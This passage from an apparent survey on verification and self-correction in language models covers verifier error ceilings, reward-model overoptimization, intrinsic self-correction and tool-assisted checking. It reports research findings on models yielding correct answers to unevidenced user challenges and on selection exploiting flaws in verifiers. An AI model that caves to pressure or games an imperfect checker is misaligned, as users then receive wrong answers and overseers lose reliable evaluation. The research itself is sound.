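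With CoVe, the 8B model's score fell by 19 points on LongFact. GPT-4o judged its answers more helpful than the unchecked 70B model's in only 9% to 15% of comparisons across the four tests, down from 24% to 41% without CoVe. The 8B model may be too small to carry out all the stages reliably. Letting CoVe consult retrieved passages helped both models on every test, but the 70B model did even better when it simply received the passages before writing.

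Results on short questions vary widely. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged CoVe's effect over several models, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonsenseQA. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 18.6% to 37.4%.

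The GPQA gain looks less impressive because the baseline score was only 18.6%. The questions normally have four options, so random guessing should get about 25%, which suggests that something went wrong with the unchecked answers. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without separate verification questions, gained even more, reaching 40.7%. The improvement may therefore have little to do with independent questions. Samanta and colleagues also ran CoVe on reasoning problems for up to ten rounds and found almost no improvement for Llama 70B or Qwen 32B.

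Training can also build this kind of check into a model. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained several small models this way in *Do I Really Know?*. One version cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers to trivia questions from 22.0% to 10.0%, while its right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.7%.

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested a simpler method related to CoVe on four commercial models from 2025. Each model read 106 case descriptions and listed diagnoses for every case. In separate prompts, it then compared the diagnoses in pairs and judged whether both were necessary or one explained the case better, a check that could remove diagnoses but not add them.

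| Model | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Wrong ones removed for each right one lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 → 121 | 133 → 79 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 → 120 | 108 → 72 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 127 → 121 | 86 → 67 | 3.2 |
| o3-pro | 135 → 126 | 48 → 40 | 0.9 |

The check helped least when the first list was already good. With o3-pro, the most accurate of the four models, it deleted nine correct diagnoses and eight wrong ones, though precision rose from 73.8% to 75.9%. These counts are small, and Sarma and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of correct diagnoses overall. But in a clinic, a missed diagnosis can matter more than an unnecessary one, and precision does not measure missed diagnoses.

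## How a verifier's errors limit accuracy

With a perfect verifier, a system could keep generating answers until one passed, and that answer would be correct. Real verifiers pass some wrong answers, so extra attempts improve accuracy only up to a limit, which is simple to calculate.

### Sampling until an answer passes

Suppose a generator gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt. The verifier passes a right answer with probability t, so its false rejection rate is 1 − t. It passes a wrong answer with probability f, its false acceptance rate. The system submits the first answer that passes, and fails if none of its N attempts does. On any one attempt, a is the chance of a right answer that passes, and s is the chance that the answer passes at all:

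$$a = tp \qquad\qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

To succeed on attempt k, the system needs k − 1 answers that fail the check, followed by one that is right and passes. Adding up the chances for all N attempts gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1} a \;=\; \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the precision ceiling, the share of passing answers that are right. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the formula also holds if the system checks all N answers and picks one at random from those that pass.

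In Iyengar's data, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. With p at 0.27 and t at 0.9, the formula gives these success rates:

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| 10 | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 62% |

With f at 0.2, five attempts already reach 57%, and no number of attempts gets past 62%.

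When the system gets only one attempt, either imperfect verifier makes it slightly worse, because a right answer that the verifier rejects has no replacement. Iyengar found a larger loss with AI agents repairing real software in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per agent, filtering the repairs through a language-model verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling can also be written as

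$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{f}{t}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}}$$

so the verifier affects it only through the ratio f/t. If f is zero, as with a program that checks formal proofs, the ceiling is 100% even if the verifier rejects most right answers. Otherwise it depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. At p = 0.01, the better of the two imperfect verifiers in the table has a ceiling of only 15%, because wrong answers so outnumber right ones.

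A stricter threshold usually lowers both f and t. This raises the accuracy ceiling, but reaching it takes more attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses this trade-off and finds that a sampling method's losses depend on both the verifier's error curve and how well the generator covers the good answers.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, both in whether they are correct and in whether the verifier accepts them. Near-identical answers violate this assumption, because a verifier that accepts one will probably accept the others.

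Each problem also has its own values of p, t and f, and using averages instead gives results that are too optimistic. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a 27% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Its measured rates give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The ceiling falls for the same reason. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 53% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, so that its average is still 27%. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the ceilings are 84% and 4%, which average 44%, below the 62% in the table.

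### Rejecting good steps

A step-level grader can wrongly reject a correct solution at any step. If it rejects 5% of good steps and these errors are independent, it passes only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, of correct 15-step solutions and 21% of correct 30-step solutions. To pass 90% of correct 15-step solutions, it could reject at most about 0.7% of good steps.

These rejections do not necessarily lower the ceiling, because flawed solutions also contain good steps that the grader can wrongly reject. Suppose each flawed solution has 15 steps, one of them wrong, and the grader misses a wrong step 20% of the time. It then passes about 10% of flawed solutions. With p at 0.27, the ceiling is 64%, almost the same as the 65% for a grader that never rejects a good step. However, the system needs about five attempts on average to get a pass, instead of 2.4.

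If the flawed solutions had only five steps, perhaps because they skipped some of the work, the verifier would check fewer steps and the ceiling would drop to 51%.

In practice, false rejections also cluster on hard problems, as with the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on new Monte Carlo labels. If a PRM always rejects a step that a problem requires, more attempts will not help. A search that checks steps as the model writes them, like that of Ma and colleagues, wastes less work on isolated false rejections because it can replace one step instead of the whole solution.

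### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the argument about a ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied short Python problems, using each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to identify passing programs that were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converts every number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

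Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot match the strong one by resampling, however many samples it draws. This was true of many of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o. The effect came mainly from problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

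Iyengar used the same kind of data to measure the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. It was only 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar nevertheless calls the result a replication.

Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 85% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are harder to detect, but it writes far fewer of them. A false acceptance rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

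Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They built a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B from its measured results. It solves 58% of problems easily (87% of the time) and finds the rest hard (13%), and the tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If all earlier attempts have failed the tests, the next attempt has these chances:

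| Attempt | Right and passes | Wrong and passes | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 58% |

Most easy problems pass on the first attempt, so a problem that is still unsolved is probably hard. The generator itself does not get worse between attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt.

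When a false pass was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts in the experiments was five or fewer for all four models shown. When the harm is ten times the benefit, the best choice under the simple model is to make no attempt with almost every generator. The pattern was weaker for the Code Llama and Command models. Their false passes rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain this difference.

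Under this rule, the share of problems solved can only rise or level off with more attempts. Later attempts replace "no answer" with a mixture of right and wrong answers, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that compares only final answers also passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found such solutions on grade-school problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for them on harder problems, with up to 256 samples per problem. People read the selected solutions and rejected those with serious gaps or errors, but ignored minor slips.

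In one case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, with a list of seven steps such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula". It did none of the calculations but still gave the correct answer, 245. It may have memorized the answer from its training data.

Accuracy generally rose with more samples whether a program or a person marked the solutions, but the gap between the two persisted. Among solutions that reached the right answer, a larger share were flawed on harder benchmarks. The share was also higher for general models than for models trained on mathematics, and even a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering, so these comparisons may not hold for current models.

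The problem affected coverage most, because each extra sample gives the model another chance to guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. With human marking, the gap between coverage and best-of-N was much smaller, which suggests that a better verifier would improve accuracy less than automatic scores imply.

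### Judges that make the same mistakes

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, can be much higher than accuracy. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar found that majority voting stalled near 43% on MATH, while 98% of the problems had a correct answer among up to 10,000 samples. Some of those answers were probably lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points. Voting converges on the generator's most common answer to each problem, so when that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to select it.

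A majority vote among several language models can judge answers more accurately than a single model if their errors differ. If each of nine judges independently passed 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, a majority would pass only 2% of the wrong answers and nearly all of the right ones. With p at 0.27, the ceiling on accuracy would rise from 62% to 95%. But if every judge passed the same wrong answers and the same right ones, the ceiling would stay at 62%.

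Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges and solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight. The experiment compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine calls:

| Share that passes on MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 50.7% | 53.4% | × 1.052 |
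| Right answers | 93.1% | 95.5% | × 1.026 |

The ceiling depends on f/t, so extra calls lower it exactly when they increase false acceptances (f) by a larger factor than true acceptances (t). They do so in the pooled MATH-500 figures.

In practice the harm was very small. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed. The share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls mostly wasted computation.

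On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judging calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. The average ceiling on accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and the share of questions the system solved with 64 candidate answers rose by 4.8 percentage points. More judging is therefore useful when judges disagree about wrong answers, but has little value when most of them accept those answers.

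### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N works differently from pass-or-fail checking, because its accuracy at large N depends on how reliable the very highest scores are. Iyengar writes this as a local precision. If right answers have score density g_c and wrong ones g_w, the chance that an answer with score y is right is

$$\eta(y) = \frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y) + (1-p)\,g_w(y)}$$

As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and accuracy approaches the value of η there, which is not necessarily high.

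An imaginary verifier gives answers one of three scores. It gives a low score to 75% of answers, of which 8% are right, and a high score to 24%, of which 90% are right. The remaining 1% get a very high score, but only 20% of them are right, because a flaw makes the verifier overrate them. The system breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Accuracy of best-of-N | Accuracy of a random pick from the answers scored high or very high |
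| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28% | 22% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 79% | 82% |
| 20 | 77% | 87% |
| 100 | 46% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 87% |

The overrated answers seldom appear among a few samples, but a thousand samples almost always include at least one, and best-of-N selects it. If the answer is instead picked at random from those the same verifier scores high or very high, accuracy levels off at 87%.

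Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this kind of decline. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to pick the best of n responses, and checked how the large model scored the winners. Its score rose with n and then fell, following

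$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here R is the improvement over a single response, d measures how much selection changes the generator's usual output, and α and β are fitted constants. The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

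The decline is slow because d grows little as n increases. If the improvement peaked at 100 samples, the formula implies that about three-quarters of it would remain at 10,000. Accuracy with the imaginary verifier falls much faster because its highest score is so misleading. Gao and colleagues measured a reward model's preferences on general instructions rather than the correctness of reasoning, so their curve may not fit a PRM for mathematics. However, the ORM of Lightman and colleagues showed a similar small decline on easy problems.

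Random error alone need not cause a decline. Gao and colleagues show that if a verifier's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score still means higher quality on average, so the noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. A decline requires either errors with a different distribution, such as occasional extreme overrating, or a systematic flaw that high-scoring answers share.

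*UniScale* (2026) offers evidence of the less harmful kind of error. Across 105,840 samples, one verifier's scores for wrong answers seemed to vary randomly rather than being systematically too high. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. However, that figure covers the whole range of scores and is a poor guide to how reliable the highest scores are. The imaginary verifier would do better on the same measure (87%, counting ties as half), yet using it to pick the best of 1,000 answers is still less accurate than a single attempt.

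More training data can extend the range over which selection helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons for training the smaller ones. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

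where M is the number of comparisons and K is the strength of selection, about ln N − 1 for best-of-N. Once K exceeds ln M, more samples bring no further benefit unless the verifier gets more data. In their idealised theory, making ten times as many samples useful takes at least about ten times as many comparisons, and a hundred times as many is enough.

A verifier's highest scores are more reliable on some tasks than on others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers, and submitted the answer it ranked first. That answer was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, well above the 81% for the pass-or-fail judges. On GPQA it was right on only 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

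### Better verifiers and the errors that remain

The limits described so far apply to a fixed verifier, and better scoring can raise them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, improved a language-model judge without training it. Their system shows Gemini 2.5 Flash two attempts at a task and prompts it to score both on a 20-level scale. The system then averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas an ordinary judge uses only the most likely level. If the model gives most of the probability to 17 and the rest to 18, the score falls between the two.

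They also repeated each evaluation and averaged the results, and asked separately about three criteria: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. On pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, one successful and one failed, they measured how often the successful attempt got the higher score:

| Change | Before | After |
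| --- | --- | --- |
| Finer scores, from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluation, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria together instead of the best single one | 76.4% | 78.3% |

One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The failed attempt never properly checked that the output stayed the same. The judge reliably noted this in its written analysis but treated it as minor, and on a five-point scale the failed attempt tied with the better one in 88 of 100 trials. With averaged scores on the 20-level scale, the two never tied and the better attempt scored higher 77 times.

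These gains only partly carry over to selection. When the system chose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, it completed 86.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 83.1% for a single attempt and 92.1% for a perfect verifier, so it achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, where it chose among one attempt from each of three models, it achieved about a quarter.

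Kwok and colleagues point out that averaging repeated evaluations reduces the random variation between them but leaves the verifier's bias unchanged, so the benefit of repetition need not conflict with Iyengar's result on MATH-500. They attribute the shrinking gains to biases that the evaluations share, and their figures fit this account. Using sixteen evaluations instead of one reduced the judge's errors from 25.3% to 22.5%, so about nine-tenths of the errors remained. On videos of robots, eight evaluations removed about a third of the errors, presumably because more of the original error was random.

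The judges in the two studies also had different tasks. Iyengar's judges had to pass or reject each answer, while Kwok and colleagues' judges had to rank one attempt above another. A judge that would pass both a right and a wrong answer can still score the right one slightly higher, so finer scores can help even where extra votes do not.

Using a better judge improved accuracy more than repeating the evaluation did. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash only turned it into scores, a single evaluation was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 77.5% for sixteen evaluations by Gemini alone. Adding fifteen more evaluations to the GPT-5.5 setup raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

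Kwok and colleagues chose among 3 to 20 attempts in their agent experiments. With so few attempts, even the imaginary verifier with the misleading top score does far better than a single attempt, so their results do not show whether finer scores would prevent a decline with hundreds or thousands of attempts.

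## When a model checks its own work and when it has outside evidence

Revising answers is riskier than using a verifier to choose among finished ones, because a model can turn right answers into wrong ones as it rewrites them. In the simplest form of revision, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information.

### When revision breaks even

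Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. Revision then repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy rises only if

$$r(1-p) > s\,p$$

If a model is right half the time, a reviewer raises its accuracy whenever r, the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, is larger than s, the share of right answers it makes wrong. If the model is right 95.5% of the time (p = 0.955), it gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer that makes 2% of the right answers wrong has to correct more than 42% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy.

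*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction on GSM8K with models including GPT-4. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, an answer key ended the process as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the other, called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to judge for itself whether its answer was right.

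| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

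Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per dataset, so its fall on GSM8K was from 191 right answers to 178. It must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones, and it had only nine wrong answers to correct. The researchers also tried three wordings of the review prompt with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 on both datasets, and accuracy fell every time.

They also traced one published success to a poor first prompt. The task was to write a sentence containing a given set of words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 in their table. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without revision, and revising those sentences lowered the score to 75.1.

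### Giving up right answers under pressure

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when a user questions an answer without offering any evidence against it. In its FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

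Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, it changed more right answers than wrong ones overall. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, and Claude 2's fell by 24.8.

The wording of the challenge strongly affected accuracy. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7.2 points and "I don't think so, are you sure?" by 22.9, although neither gives the model any information about the question. So the experiment measures deference to the user as well as the ability to recheck an answer. Training can reduce this deference. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B on artificial conversations of this kind, its loss of accuracy shrank by 60%. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier,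 and current ones may lose less accuracy when challenged.

### Why questioning single facts can still work

These results seem to conflict with the success of Chain-of-Verification, which also uses no outside information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a review of research up to May 2024. The review found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Many of the reported gains depended on answer keys or weak first prompts. Models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback, but they were bad at producing it themselves.

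The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. Kamoi and colleagues' main example is Chain-of-Verification, which splits a list into claims that the model can check one at a time. But easy checking doesn't guarantee a gain. They also count the sentence-writing task as easy to check, and Huang and colleagues found that revision made good first attempts at it worse.

Lists are also easier to improve because the model can delete a wrong name, whereas it can correct a wrong answer to a mathematics problem only by finding the right one. Most names in the Wikidata drafts were wrong, so there were few correct ones that the check could remove by mistake.

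Hiding the draft seems to matter less than either of these. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% with the full history in view. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the same session did worse than a fresh one. The study is small, and Song discarded one run because the records were unreliable. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives reason to expect a large effect, because it found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when these appear as someone else's.

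Models also do more than copy an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice changed their visible first answer 8.8% of the time, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had secretly replaced that answer with a wrong one. Hiding an answer does not make the next attempt independent. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with those it gave after long reasoning and found that the full reasoning often led to the same wrong answer.

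Changing the question is a better way to make the check somewhat independent. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, hide one condition of the problem and ask the model to recover it from the answer. Suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the model's answer is that they have 41 together. The researchers then ask the model how many books Keith has if Jason has 21 and the total is 41. If the model gets 20, it keeps 41 as its answer. Otherwise it tries again, with a note that 41 is probably wrong.

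With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 51.3% to 65.2%, while an ordinary review lowered it to 48.7%. On a set of factual questions, the method reached 48.0%, compared with 43.4% for Chain-of-Verification and 40.3% for a single answer. The check can fail when a model misreads the problem the same way both times, because the model can then recover the hidden number from a wrong answer.

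### Self-correction in newer models

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on word games and several kinds of reasoning. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires substituting them into the formula. The tests also included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

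They report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Converting these to shares of the wrong and right answers shows how close each case came to breaking even:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Repairs needed to break even | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Mistral Large, BBEH multiple choice | 27.8% → 26.5% | 35% | 13% | 12% |
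| Mistral Large, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 80.9% → 82.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

On SAT, all five models improved, and none changed more than a few right answers to wrong ones. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain was larger where two language-model judges had rated the answers easier to check (correlation 0.65). This fits Kamoi and colleagues' explanation well.

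The result on Humanity's Last Exam is much weaker evidence of self-correction. Mistral Large changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. If the questions have ten or fewer options, a model that is right 9.5% of the time would improve on average by switching every answer to another option at random. The gain was also only six questions in 200, which is not statistically significant.

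Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over several fresh answers. Their results therefore show that revision can help these models, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### Choosing a different model as the checker

If a model shares its own blind spots, another model may make a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured

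$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the gain is precision minus the accuracy of a single attempt. The gain is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time. A verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. A verifier that accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones is right 92.5% of the time, only 2.5 points more, but its gain is 6.6 points.

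The measure assumes that the solver has unlimited attempts. To test whether it was useful in practice, the researchers ran 144 solver-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain generally improved more.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking other models in the same family, and most from checking models of a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the solver's. Reasoning training widened the gap between checking themselves and checking other families. It made the Qwen models better at checking other families but reduced their gain from checking themselves.

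Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The phrases appeared in 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which gained somewhat from self-checking.

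The search shows that the models write as if they were checking, but not whether the checks find errors. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after first reaching an answer, using five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

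So models probably have not already fixed most of their errors by rechecking finished answers. They may still catch errors before giving a first answer, which the study did not count as reflection. But a simpler explanation that also fits both studies is that a model that has missed an error usually misses it again when it rechecks with the same knowledge and tendencies.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and a form of SAT than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Unlike a request for a list, a single factual question often cannot be split into easier ones.

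### Searching the web and running code

Outside evidence can supply information the model lacks. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let a model use a tool before criticising its answer. For factual questions, the model wrote Google queries and read a short extract from the top result. For mathematics, it wrote a program, and a Python interpreter returned the result or an error message. The model then revised its answer, for up to three or four rounds.

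The researchers also ran the same procedure without the tool's output, which shows how much the evidence itself contributed. These are the results for ChatGPT, with three sets of factual questions followed by three sets of mathematics problems:

| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
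| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on factual questions. In mathematics, the interpreter added only one or two points, although Gou and colleagues stress the importance of external feedback. An interpreter shows when a program has crashed or returned an implausible number, but a program that adds two quantities instead of subtracting them runs without an error. With an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, accuracy on SVAMP fell from 84.0% to 80.7% even with the interpreter.

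ChatGPT still had trouble recognizing when to leave an answer alone. It scored 83.9% on GSM8K when an answer key limited revision to wrong answers, 5.7 points higher than when it revised every answer. The difference implies that revising every answer made about 8% of the right ones wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues add that a search engine could have helped with the first answer too, so a gain from searching afterwards does not show that it is best to search during correction. The evidence on when to provide outside information is mixed. With ChatGPT, CRITIC scored an average of 8.2 points higher than a system that searched while answering. But Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did better when it received retrieved passages before writing than when it used them in Chain-of-Verification.

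Longer texts need a search for each claim. The fact-checker SAFE, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, splits a response into facts as FActScore does but checks them against Google results. Its developers built it to score responses, but its verdicts could also guide a revision. The choice of source affects those verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia and found that the number of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with the original count, compared with 0.82 for unsupported facts. The lower figure makes sense, because a claim can be labelled unsupported when the search simply fails to find the right page.

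Retrieved evidence can also be false, and a model may follow it over its own correct knowledge. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models read documents that contradicted the correct answer. In a baseline condition meant to measure compliance, they gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time and never the correct one. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, but a retrieval check still needs some way to judge its sources.

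### Using formal solvers

Mathematical software can check much more than whether a program runs. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, combine a language model with tools that include SymPy, which does algebra, and Z3, which tests whether a set of constraints can all hold. The system checks each solution in two directions:

1. It starts from the answer and tests it against the conditions of the problem, for example by substituting it into the original equations.
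2. If the answer passes, the system goes through the main claims of the solution in order and looks for the first that does not follow.
3. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or the plan for checking it. A revised solution has to pass both checks again.

The two checks catch different errors. A solution that finds one root of an equation but misses another passes the first check, because the root it found is correct. The second check should show that the solution is incomplete.

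On 170 competition problems, BiVerify raised average accuracy across seven model settings from 45.6% to 65.7%. It corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong. At that rate of new errors, correcting about 3.4% of the wrong answers would have been enough to keep accuracy unchanged. Self-Refine, which has no tools, reached 52.2%.

Accuracy rose by an average of 29 points in the four settings where models did not reason at length before answering, and by 8 points in the three where they did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini went from 22.9% to 70.6%. Turning extended reasoning on raised the accuracy of its first answers to 50.6%, so part of the apparent gain from verification may come from extra reasoning. Zou and colleagues limited every method to the same number of rounds but not to the same amount of computation.

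The most accurate setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning, stayed at 88.8% under BiVerify and fell to 83.5% under Self-Refine. Strong models are hard to improve because they have few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. If BiVerify spoiled 4.1% of the right answers of a model that was 95.5% accurate, it would have to repair 87% of the wrong ones to break even.

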